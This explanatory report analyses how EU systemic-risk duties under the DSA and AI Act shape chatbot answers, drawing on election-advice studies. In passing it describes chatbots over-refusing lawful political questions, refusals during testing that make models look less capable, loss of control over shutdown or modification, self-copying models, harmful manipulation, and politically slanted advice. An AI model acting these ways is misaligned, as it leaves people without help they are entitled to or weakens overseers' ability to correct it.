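# Systemic risk assessment of general-purpose AI models and its effect on what they say

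## The two European laws and how a chatbot's answers are shaped

A systemic risk assessment is a company's written analysis of the large-scale harm that its service or AI model could do to society or people's rights. Two European Union laws require one. The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, applies to the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places a similar duty on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both laws also require companies to reduce the risks they find. A social network can do this by removing posts or ranking them lower, and a chatbot company can do it by changing what its chatbot answers.

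### A voter asks for advice

Elections illustrate the choices involved. In March 2026, during Hungary's election campaign, researchers at a Berlin-based civil liberties group gave ChatGPT and Google's Gemini a list of a voter's policy views and asked, "Who should I vote for?" Each list copied the official positions of either the governing Fidesz or the opposition Tisza, so the researchers knew the right match in advance. Their preliminary findings, in Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), were mixed. Gemini openly recommended Fidesz to the voter with Fidesz views. In the other combinations, the chatbots wrote a long analysis that leaned towards particular parties without quite telling the voter what to do, sometimes after formally refusing to decide for them. ChatGPT never put Tisza first for the voter who agreed with Tisza on everything, and mentioned the party in only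 20% of its answers. Neither chatbot often pointed the voter to a better tool. The percentages are rough because the test used only ten runs per profile, on the free versions.

A company has some say over whether its chatbot answers, hedges with warnings and ranges, links to an official site or an established voting tool, or refuses. One such tool is the Dutch StemWijzer, where voters answer 30 questions and an open method matches their replies to party positions (Euronews, 2025). According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026), a Los Angeles voter photographed her ballot and asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude whom to vote for. Claude refused at first. When she then asked for links to progressive groups and some help with strategy, it sent her to voter guides and advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor.

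Companies set different limits on what their AI products say about elections, and one company's limits may differ between products. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found that Google's default search still left AI text out of election results, while Gemini and the search engine's AI Mode answered election questions. He also cited a press report that the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI will readily endorse candidates.

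In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) tried to measure what voters lose when a chatbot refuses to recommend a party. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences of 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election and asked it to recommend a party to each. For a slim majority, it picked a party closer to the voter's views than the one they had chosen, while in just over 10% of cases its advice risked a worse match. The gain was larger among people with little formal education or interest in politics, so a refusal would hurt them most. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as a standard matching formula did, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. The comparison also covers only three issues (taxes and spending, immigration, and climate), and people vote for many other reasons.

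At least one regulator has examined biases of this kind and asked that chatbots refuse to give voting advice. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established voting tools. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that in over 56% of cases the chatbots ranked either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first. The authority's vice-chair called on developers to prevent the use of their systems for voting advice, according to Firstpost's *Don't let AI chatbots tell you how to vote*.

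### What each law covers

The DSA regulates search engines and intermediaries, which are services that carry or store other people's content. It entered into force on 16 November 2022 and has applied to all intermediaries in the EU since 17 February 2024, according to the European Sources Online chronology. Only platforms and search engines that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated for the strictest rules must assess systemic risks. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets the threshold for designation at 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population. The Commission adopted the first designations on 25 April 2023. A service then has four months to comply, so the oldest of these duties date from August 2023.

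There are now 28 designated services. ChatGPT was designated as a search engine on 31 August 2026 and must meet the extra duties by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission supervises each designated service with the authority of the country where the service has its EU base, which for ChatGPT is Ireland. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

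Much of the AI Act sorts AI systems by the danger of their use, from banned practices such as social scoring down to uses with minimal risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models. Their providers have had duties since 2 August 2025, but only providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, according to *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe. The law presumes that a model belongs in that group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

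The Commission alone enforces this chapter, through its AI Office, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11*. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, wherever the company has its headquarters, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for firms with an annual turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million under the AI Act and €600 million under the DSA. The Commission can also fine a company under the AI Act for withholding documents from it.

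The DSA duty applies to a service, while the AI Act duty applies to a model, which may run inside many services. However, Calvet-Bademunt and Barata (2024) pointed out in *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act* that the AI Office sits in the same Commission department that enforces the DSA. They worried that a political body would judge broadly worded harms under both laws.

### Illegal content and lawful but harmful content

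The DSA treats anything that existing EU or national law forbids offline as illegal online too. The preamble's examples of illegal content include hate speech that is against the law, terrorist content, images of child sexual abuse and the sale of counterfeit goods. Under the preamble, an eyewitness video of a crime is not illegal merely because it shows the crime.

Lawful but harmful content is legal speech that people think causes harm, such as much false information. The DSA does not ban it, but in the preamble the lawmakers ask designated services to also consider "information which is not illegal, but contributes to the systemic risks" when they assess risks, and to pay particular attention to misleading content and disinformation. The risks they list include harm to elections. They also ask companies to give "particular consideration to the impact on freedom of expression" when choosing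 a remedy.

The AI Act has no comparable general category of illegal content. Whether its systemic risk rules apply depends on what a model can do and how far the harm could spread, so the lawfulness of a single answer is not enough to determine this.

Nearly everything in the Hungarian test was lawful. ChatGPT steered half of its Tisza-minded voters towards the Democratic Coalition, a small party with little chance of entering parliament, and regularly discussed parties that were not standing. This is poor advice that a risk assessment about elections might well single out, but it is legal. The dispute is about lawful answers, since hardly anyone objects when a model refuses to write something illegal.

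### Four places where a company can change an answer

A company can intervene at four points between a user's question and the text on the screen. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes all four for one chatbot.

The first influence on a chatbot's answers is its training. A language model learns to write from a vast body of text, and the company then trains it further to favour some kinds of answer over others. Anthropic rewards Claude for responses that fit a set of values and traits, including treating different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. The effect is stored in the model's internal numbers, where nobody can read it directly, and it carries over into products that other firms build with the model. Atkinson and Saproza consider the influence of such trained-in values on party recommendations "all but impossible to trace".

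A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company puts before every conversation and that users do not normally see. Anthropic uses one to repeat its rules on political neutrality in every conversation on Claude.ai. A system prompt can be changed quickly. When France called a snap election in the summer of 2024, the training data for the Claude model then in use ended in April and did not include the new date. Anthropic added information about that cutoff to the system prompt and to an on-screen banner, and did not need to retrain the model. A system prompt affects fewer products than training does, because a firm that builds its own product on the model usually writes its own instructions.

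Filters are separate programs, often small models called classifiers, that check the user's message or the model's text. They can block an answer or flag the conversation for review. Anthropic has classifiers that look for signs of election abuse, such as deceptive campaigning or false information about how to vote. A company can alter an output instead of blocking it. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now draws requested scenes of election interference as cartoons, so that nobody mistakes them for photographs.

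Finally, the choice of web sources shapes a chatbot's answers. When a chatbot searches the web, the model receives the text of the pages it finds along with the question, and relies on that text in its answer. When Anthropic asked two of its models more than 600 questions about the US midterms, they searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. OpenAI has gone further by choosing specific suppliers. It uses the nonprofit Democracy Works for registration rules and polling places, and the Associated Press for vote counts. In 2024, OpenAI had ChatGPT send people who asked where to vote in the European Parliament election to the Parliament's official site. But chatbots often omit such referrals. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of American voter questions, found that 39.4% of ChatGPT's answers and 55.6% of Google AI's mentioned the state's official election site.

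These four are hard to tell apart from the outside. The newspaper account of the Los Angeles voter attributed Claude's first refusal to training, but a line in the standing instructions could have looked the same to her.

### Why this differs from removing a post

When a platform removes a user's post, the DSA requires the platform to explain the removal and lets the user appeal to the platform or to an out-of-court body, as the European Commission's *The Digital Services Act* sets out. These rights depend on somebody having written a text and the platform having made a decision about it. They fit a chatbot's answer badly, because the company's own model writes the text and there is no outside author to notify. The person who asked never sees the answer an earlier version would have given, and probably does not know that there was one.

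The scale differs as well. If a platform deletes one post about a party, others stay up. A new line in a chatbot's standing instructions reaches all the app's users at once, and a change in training reaches everyone who uses the model. A closer comparison is probably a change to a platform's ranking algorithm, which also affects all its users, mostly without their noticing.

Chatbots' answers also vary from one run to the next. Liberties found that ChatGPT, given identical Fidesz-aligned views, put the voter's match with the party MSZP at 25–35% in one answer and 60–70% in another. Changing a chatbot's training or instructions therefore changes how often certain answers come up, and a single screenshot proves very little. Detecting the change requires asking the same question many times before and after it.

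### The question and the evidence

A refusal alone does not show whether the risk duties in these two laws push companies to make their models refuse, hedge or reword lawful answers. Atkinson and Saproza recount that before the 2024 US election, OpenAI announced that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even when users asked outright. No AI Act duty applied to its models at the time. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of their 2026 election measures deal mainly with the United States and Brazil and mention neither European law. Companies have their own reasons to be careful about elections, and some reasons to be less careful. Bernard notes that AI companies face attacks from the American right over bias, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic count a refusal to discuss political topics against a model in their bias tests.

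Showing that a law affected a chatbot's answers would take evidence that a company identified a risk, that it adopted a measure because the law required it, and that the model's answers then changed. Different sources cover different steps. The two laws, and the voluntary Code of Practice that the EU published for model providers in July 2025, show what companies have to do. The risk reports and audits of designated platforms show how companies have handled lawful speech under the older law, though mostly speech by users. Enforcement cases show what the Commission is willing to punish, and civil-society groups have criticised both the reports and the enforcement. Experiments like the Hungarian one measure a model's answers but rarely show why it gives them. A DSA risk assessment of ChatGPT could link a named risk to a change in a chatbot's answers, but none is public yet.

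## What counts as a systemic risk under each law

Companies have to assess only the risks that the law treats as systemic, so each law's wording determines which chatbot answers they must assess. The DSA lists kinds of harm without defining "systemic risk", while the AI Act defines the term rather narrowly.

### The DSA's four groups of risk

Article 34(1) of the DSA, which the Council of the EU (2022) published in its final wording, obliges designated services to assess any systemic risk that stems from the design, functioning or use of the service. Every assessment has to cover four groups:

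- the spread of illegal content through the service
- harm to fundamental rights, including human dignity, private life, data protection, freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination, children's rights and consumer protection
- harm to "civic discourse and electoral processes, and public security"
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, or people's physical and mental well-being

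The list is a minimum, and its terms are broad. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a comparison of the two laws, argues that the list could cover even a platform's damage to the climate.

The preamble gives examples for three of the four groups. Illegal content includes sales of illegally traded animals. Risks to rights can come from people who file abusive complaints to silence others, or from interfaces that exploit children's inexperience. Risks to health and well-being include coordinated disinformation campaigns and addictive design. The fourth group, civic discourse and elections, is the closest to political speech, but the lawmakers wrote only one sentence on it, which adds almost nothing to the article. Hacker and colleagues attribute this to lasting disagreement among member states about platforms' responsibility for political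 speech.

Companies also have to weigh how probable and how severe a harm is, because fitting one of these groups is not enough to make it systemic. The preamble suggests considering how many people the harm could affect and whether anyone could undo the damage. A wrong answer might count as systemic if everybody who asks gets it, but probably not if only one user does.

### The AI Act's definition

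The European Commission's *Article 3* defines systemic risk under the AI Act in point 65. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", meaning to the companies and products that build on the model.

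The examples in the preamble are much broader. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists major accidents, help with weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, but also disinformation, negative effects on democratic processes, and "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". Much of this resembles the risks covered by the DSA. But a recital only helps to interpret a law and cannot add a risk that falls outside the definition.

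A lot therefore hangs on the words "specific to", which Hacker and colleagues found could mean three things:

- The kind of risk exists only in the most advanced models. Almost nothing would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- The most advanced models make the risk markedly more probable or more severe. Help with weapons would qualify if a new model gave an attacker much more of it than an old one.
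- The risk comes from any ability that advanced models have, including abilities they share with weaker ones, such as writing text. Nearly any harmful answer could then qualify.

Hacker and colleagues prefer the broadest of these readings but conclude that the law supports the one that compares risk levels. The Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmark scores and computing power, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation counted as such a capability. The Commission's guidelines support the same conclusion.

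The condition about the EU market, which the DSA lacks, is awkward too. If it refers only to commerce, the risk of a chatbot misleading voters might not count, however grave the harm. Hacker and colleagues argue for a wider reading, in which the EU's market is a legal order that includes fundamental rights. The definition partly supports this reading because it treats harm to rights as one way of affecting the market, but they admit that the wording is not conclusive.

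### User numbers and computing power

Under the DSA, a service's number of users alone triggers the duty to assess systemic risk. The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users over six months, and it remains the same in the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). The count includes anyone who sees content on the service, with or without an account. A service loses its designation after a full year below the threshold.

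Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. As a quick test, the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) for each token (a fragment of text). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, while training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ and exceed it.

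A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model's capabilities pose no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the factors the Commission must consider, such as the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data. User numbers are also a factor, so reach plays a secondary part in the AI Act.

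The threshold is also becoming outdated, because it reflects the technology of 2023 and tens of models were about to pass it, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Experts and EU governments had urged an update. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 and set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk. In late July 2026, the threshold in the law was still 10²⁵.

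One law's trigger can be met without the other's. A search engine with 50 million users that writes its answers with a small model would have systemic-risk duties under the DSA, but the model would probably not trigger those in the AI Act. A very capable model sold only to a few pharmaceutical companies would trigger the AI Act's duties but not the DSA's.

### Where the harm comes from, and whether free speech counts

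The DSA's lawmakers were concerned with harm that arises when a service spreads something among its users, for example through a recommendation algorithm. The AI Act's lawmakers saw the danger in what a model can do and in its spread into other companies' products. Hacker and colleagues call the first kind of spread horizontal and the second vertical. A chatbot's answer doesn't fit either category perfectly, because it goes from the company's own model to one person at a time.

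The DSA is more explicit about freedom of expression. Article 34(1) names it, together with media freedom and pluralism, among the rights that a service may harm. A company must therefore assess whether its own restrictions threaten speech. If a designated chatbot refused to answer lawful political questions from millions of people, those refusals could be a systemic risk.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights only in general. These include freedom of expression, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects, but neither the definition nor Recital 110 names it. It would also be hard to argue that over-refusal is "specific to" the most advanced models, as the definition requires, because weak models refuse harmless questions too. Providers therefore have a clear legal reason to examine whether their models help terrorists, but a much weaker one to examine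 whether they refuse to answer voters' questions.

### Four answers, two laws

No court has ruled on how either law applies to answers like the four below, so the classification is based on the laws' wording. It assumes that the chatbot is part of a designated service and runs on a model that the AI Act covers.

| Chatbot's answer | Systemic risk under the DSA? | Systemic risk under the AI Act? |
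|---|---|---|
| A wrong polling date | Yes, if many voters could receive it | Doubtful |
| Help with a biological weapon | Probably | Yes |
| A consistent political slant | Probably | Unclear |
| A false statement about a living person | Only as part of a pattern | Doubtful |

Hacker and colleagues place false claims about voting procedures under the DSA's heading on elections. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) is devoted to that heading. The harm also meets the preamble's test of irreversibility, because someone misled into turning up a day late cannot vote.

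Under the AI Act, invented or false information is hard to classify as a systemic risk because weaker models produce it more often. Hacker and colleagues cite rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, but the comparison illustrates the legal test. The Act defines risk as probability combined with severity, so at these rates each GPT-4 error would have to do more than about 1.4 times as much harm (40 divided by 29) for the risk to rise. This is possible, because a stronger model writes more convincingly and may cite sources that look sound. Hacker and colleagues think this leaves "a narrow road" at best to treating such errors as a systemic risk, even though the Code of Practice mentions them among the things for providers to consider.

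The AI Act clearly covers the biological weapon case. Recital 110 lists lowered barriers to weapons development as a risk, a more capable model can give an attacker more help, and every product built on the model may carry the same danger. The DSA does not mention such weapons, but its categories of public security and public health are broad enough to cover them. Where the law forbids publishing the instructions, the model's answer would also be illegal content.

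A political slant is harder to classify. The Dutch data protection authority found that chatbots mostly put one of the same two parties first, which could affect elections and civic discourse under the DSA. It might also count as discrimination, since the Charter's ban covers political opinion. For the AI Act, the nearest evidence concerns social bias, and it is mixed. Hacker and colleagues review some studies that found training reduces open bias in larger models and others that found hidden bias grows with size. They still conclude that large-scale discrimination qualifies as a systemic risk, partly because more people use and trust advanced models. A political slant could qualify by the same reasoning, but that reasoning depends heavily on reach, which does not satisfy the separate condition that the risk be specific to a model's capabilities.

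ChatGPT once falsely connected a Norwegian man with the murder of children. Hacker and colleagues consider this a serious harm to him, but one that may not be systemic if such cases remain exceptional. Defamation and data protection laws are a more natural remedy for one person. If a chatbot regularly produced false claims that real people had committed crimes, it could pose a systemic risk to dignity and private life under the DSA, and some of its statements might be illegal content. Under the AI Act, treating this as a systemic risk would face the same obstacle as in the case of the wrong polling date.

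If these classifications are right, legal pressure on ordinary political answers should come mainly from the DSA, and that pressure would apply only to designated services. The AI Act would add pressure only if its definition of systemic risk were read broadly.

### Weaker models can cause the same harm

Hacker and colleagues think the AI Act is plainly wrong to tie systemic risk to the most advanced models. People have used image models well behind the frontier to make fake sexual pictures of real women and girls, and the age of the software does not reduce the harm to the victims. A false claim about an election also does just as much damage when a cheaper model writes it.

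They also describe a "moving target problem". When better models appear, an older one may no longer count among the most advanced, even if just as many people use it for the same things. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that the group will change, referring to the most advanced models "at that point in time". So far the fixed threshold has had the opposite effect, since models that pass it stay above it and others keep joining them. The problem would arise if the Commission raised the threshold to keep up with the frontier, because some models would then lose the presumption without any change in what they do.

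The cut-off has a reasonable defence, most of which Hacker and colleagues accept. Lawmakers may want to spare small companies, give everyone a clear line, and focus enforcement on the most likely sources of danger. Under Recital 111 (artificialintelligenceact.eu), thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. Computing power is probably a much better predictor of whether a model can help design a pathogen than of whether it gets a polling date right. But Hacker and colleagues object to the Act making the cut-off part of the definition of systemic risk. They would define the risk by its harm and state separately which models have duties, much as the DSA does with its user threshold.

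Dropping the requirement that a risk be specific to advanced capabilities would be tidier but worse for speech. Providers would have to assess false and biased answers of every kind, many of them lawful. The hardest question under the DSA, who decides when lawful speech harms society, would then arise under the AI Act too.

### The Meroni objection

EU law has no settled meaning for "civic discourse" or "society as a whole". Liberties, the civil liberties group that ran the Hungarian test, needed more than 40 pages to propose a reading of the DSA's heading on elections and civic discourse in *Identifying, analysing, assessing and mitigating potential negative effects on civic discourse*. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* describes a "virtuous loop" in the DSA's system but still calls the assessments "unknown territory for industry, academics, and regulators alike". Carey (2025) argues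 in *Regulating Uncertainty* that lawmakers built uncertainty into the AI Act instead of resolving it.

Some legal scholars argue that the vague wording of both laws leaves to others political decisions that the EU's treaties reserve for its legislature, the European Parliament and the Council. Hacker and colleagues list this constitutional objection among the criticisms of the two laws.

The charge rests on the Meroni doctrine. In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), an Italian steel company challenged a levy on scrap metal. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let private bodies run the scheme. The court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if judges can check their use against objective criteria. But it may not delegate wide discretion to balance competing aims, because whoever receives that discretion makes policy in place of the institution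 the treaties made responsible.

Later judgments clarified the limits. In the *Short Selling* case of 2014, the court let an EU agency keep its emergency power to restrict certain financial trades because the legislature had strictly limited that power. In a 2012 case about patrols at sea, it struck down rules, adopted by the Council outside the legislative process, that let border guards stop ships and detain people. The court held that such serious interference with fundamental rights required a decision by the legislature.

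Applied to systemic risk, the objection is that judges have little to check a company's assessment against, because there is no objective measure of healthy civic discourse. If a false but lawful claim is spreading before an election, a platform could push it down the ranking, label it or leave it alone, and could defend any of these as proportionate. A legislature has already decided which speech is illegal, but when content is lawful, the company decides whether the danger to society justifies limiting someone's freedom of expression. The Commission, which is part of the executive, then supervises that decision, so the legislature has no part in the choice at either stage.

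The objection is strongest for platforms, which act on what other people write. It is weaker for AI models, because a provider that changes its model's answers is mostly controlling its own product. It still applies to some extent, because people increasingly use chatbots the way they use search engines, and a provider can make lawful information easier or harder to find.

The best reply is that neither law delegates public power as the High Authority did in *Meroni*, where private bodies could charge other companies. Platforms and AI companies would choose their rankings and answers anyway, and the two laws make them examine choices that they used to make unsupervised. The legislature made the basic political decision when it chose which interests to protect. In the DSA it also required measures to be reasonable, proportionate and attentive to fundamental rights. The EU's court has accepted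 open-ended terms in media and platform law before, partly because technology changes and companies need room to choose their methods. Judges can also review any fine the Commission imposes.

Some lawyers add that Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, on assessing and reducing risks, do not authorise the Commission to demand new restrictions on particular lawful views. On this reading, a platform might have to make its ranking algorithm less likely to spread rumours in general, but nobody could order it to suppress a specific opinion. This would remove much of the constitutional problem, but the EU's courts have not confirmed the reading, and even a neutral change to an algorithm can affect some opinions more than others.

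The reply is persuasive as long as companies really choose. It is weaker when the Commission threatens fines to press for one particular treatment of lawful speech, because an executive body is then deciding a question that the legislature left open. Proportionality offers only limited protection, since the more serious the Commission judges a risk to be, the more restriction it can call proportionate. The EU's court has not yet applied the Meroni doctrine to a law of this kind.

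## What companies must do once a risk is identified

The DSA lists measures that companies can take to reduce a systemic risk and requires them to publish their reports. The AI Act covers risk reduction in only a few lines, so most of the detail for AI models comes from the Code of Practice. The Code names refusals as one way to reduce a risk.

### The yearly cycle under the DSA

A designated service must finish its first risk assessment by the time its extra duties begin, and repeat it at least once a year. Article 34 also requires an assessment before the service introduces a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on its risks. The law does not define "critical", but for a chatbot, a new underlying model or a memory of past conversations might qualify.

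The assessment must examine these causes of harm: recommendation and other algorithms, content moderation, the terms of service and how the company enforces them, ad selection, and the use of data. Companies must also consider deliberate abuse, such as networks of fake accounts, and differences between regions and languages. They must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the Commission on request.

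Article 35 then requires measures that are reasonable, proportionate, effective and tailored to the risks found. It gives eleven kinds of measure as examples, and a company may choose others. Several would suit a chatbot:

- changing the design or functioning of the service
- changing the terms of service or their enforcement
- testing and adapting algorithms
- giving users more information in the interface
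- protecting children, for instance with age checks
- clearly marking deepfakes

Other measures make more sense for a social network, such as handling complaints about illegal content faster, changing the advertising system, or working with "trusted flaggers", the organisations whose reports of illegal content get priority. The rest of the list covers stronger internal supervision and cooperation with other platforms through codes of conduct.

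Article 35 does not list refusing to answer among its measures, but a company could present a refusal as a change in how the service functions or as enforcement of its terms. Article 35 would still require the company to give particular weight to the effect on fundamental rights. Refusing to answer an election question is hard to defend as proportionate if a link to the official election site would reduce the risk just as well.

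The Commission receives the report when the company completes it, but the public waits much longer. An independent firm audits each designated service every year, and the company has three months after receiving the audit to publish it with the risk assessment and the measures taken, leaving out confidential information if it chooses. Companies had to assess the risks of the first designated services by August 2023, but the public couldn't read the results until November 2024, about 15 months later. On the same timetable, OpenAI would publish ChatGPT's first report around April 2028.

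### Article 55 and the Code's signatories

Article 55 of the AI Act gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The article has no list of measures like the DSA's, no yearly deadline and no duty to publish. It also lacks the DSA's instruction to consider fundamental rights when choosing a measure.

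The Code's safety chapter turns these duties into a procedure. Nine independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may also prove compliance in other ways. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

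The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, had about two dozen names. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code, including the safety chapter. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. No major Chinese developer signed. A company that doesn't sign still has the duties in Article 55 if its model is classed as having systemic risk. For a small firm without such a model, signing the safety chapter has little practical effect. In a statement published with the final text, the chapter's chairs wrote that they had expected only about 5 to 15 providers to have systemic risk duties.

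### From identifying a risk to reporting it

Each signatory first writes a general framework for judging and reducing the risks of its models. It must finish this at least two weeks before a model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. Each model then goes through a cycle, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full:

1. The company identifies risks. It starts from five broad types (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole), keeps the risks that meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, and adds four that the Code makes mandatory.
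2. It writes scenarios of how the model could lead to each harm.
3. It tests the model and gathers other evidence, such as past incidents and expert interviews. From this it estimates how probable and how severe the harm is, either in figures or with a label such as "moderate".
4. It decides whether each risk is acceptable by comparing the results with tiers that it has defined in advance. A tier is a measurable level of capability, and the company has to leave a safety margin.
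5. If a risk is not acceptable, the company adds safeguards or restricts or withholds the model, and then starts again from the first step.
6. It describes all this in a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the day of release.

A signatory to the Code may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The DSA has no comparable test, and a platform can keep running with a serious risk as long as its mitigation measures are adequate. But signatories define the Code's risk tiers themselves, so the strictness of its test depends a lot on how they define them.

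The Code's examples of safeguards in the fifth step include filtering the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and opening access in stages. Another example is "fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests or provide unhelpful responses" (fine-tuning is further training). Training a model to refuse is therefore a method the Code recommends, but providers may use a different one.

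The Code's preamble favours methods that reduce a danger while keeping useful abilities, such as limiting help with biological weapons without unduly hampering biomedical work. But none of the measures requires a company to count how many harmless requests its safeguards block. The instructions for testing treat refusals as a technical problem. A model that refuses to perform a test may look less capable than it is, so the company must give its testers enough engineering support to find and fix such refusals.

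The Model Report to the AI Office must list the topics on which the company wants the model to refuse, explain the principles the model should follow and include the system prompt. Signatories have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. An earlier draft required them to publish redacted versions of the documents. When the drafters weakened this in March 2025, Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that secrecy had become the default.

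After release, a company usually has to update the report on its most capable models every six months, or sooner if new tools, further training or a serious incident undermine its reasons for calling the risks acceptable. The company must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days if its model contributed to it, and has 15 days to report a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. On 17 July 2026, the AI Office and the signatories discussed how information about real-world use could complement tests done before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. User feedback, one of the sources suggested in the Code, could also reveal needless refusals if companies looked for them.

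### Harmful manipulation and the other mandatory risks

Signatories must assess four risks whatever their own analysis finds. The first is that a model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. The second is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The third is that a model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. The fourth is harmful manipulation, the only one of the four that has much to do with ordinary conversation.

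The Future of Life Institute's copy of the final text defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model helps someone bring about "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The targets must be large numbers of people or those who make important decisions, and the means can be persuasion, deception or messages tailored to the recipient. The definition includes models that significantly enhance these three capabilities, particularly over several turns of conversation and where people "are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect such influence". The text adds that such capabilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights, including by exploiting people based on protected characteristics such as ethnicity or religion.

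A campaign made up entirely of true statements could meet this definition if it targeted people closely enough, because deception is only one of the three means. The definition also covers changed beliefs, even if nobody acts on them. It does not cover all election leaflets, because the targets must be large populations or important decision-makers and the effect must be a "distortion", which the Code does not define. The glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs, but it has no entry for persuasion or manipulation. Each company therefore has to decide for itself when persuading people becomes distorting their views.

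### How discrimination came off the mandatory list

Discrimination used to be a mandatory risk too. It was one of five in the second draft, which the European Commission (2025) dates to 19 December 2024. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) calls it "large-scale, illegal discrimination", for example when many organisations use a biased model to make important decisions about people. A note specified that this did not cover the lawful exercise of freedom of expression. False content was not listed separately. Companies had to consider "illegal or otherwise harmful content" only when they looked for additional risks.

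The second draft described manipulation mostly by its effects on public life, such as large-scale election interference and campaigns that distort public debate. Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* criticised this for letting providers decide for themselves whether something amounted to election manipulation. The final version has the same problem.

In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination from the mandatory list to an appendix of risks "for potential consideration", along with privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes, sexual images of children, and violent, hateful or false content. A provider had to assess one of these risks only if it was foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. The draft also removed the reference to elections and narrowed the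 definition of manipulation to cases where the model leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, in a way likely to cause significant harm on a large scale.

The drafters explained in the third draft that they wanted the mandatory list to contain only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called some of the removed risks serious but thought other laws dealt with them better, including the DSA, the EU's data protection law and the AI Act's own rules for finished AI systems. According to *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter from ARTICLE 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other groups and researchers, the drafters also argued that compliance would be easier if the Code built on companies' existing safety frameworks, and that risks to rights arise more clearly in finished products than in the underlying models.

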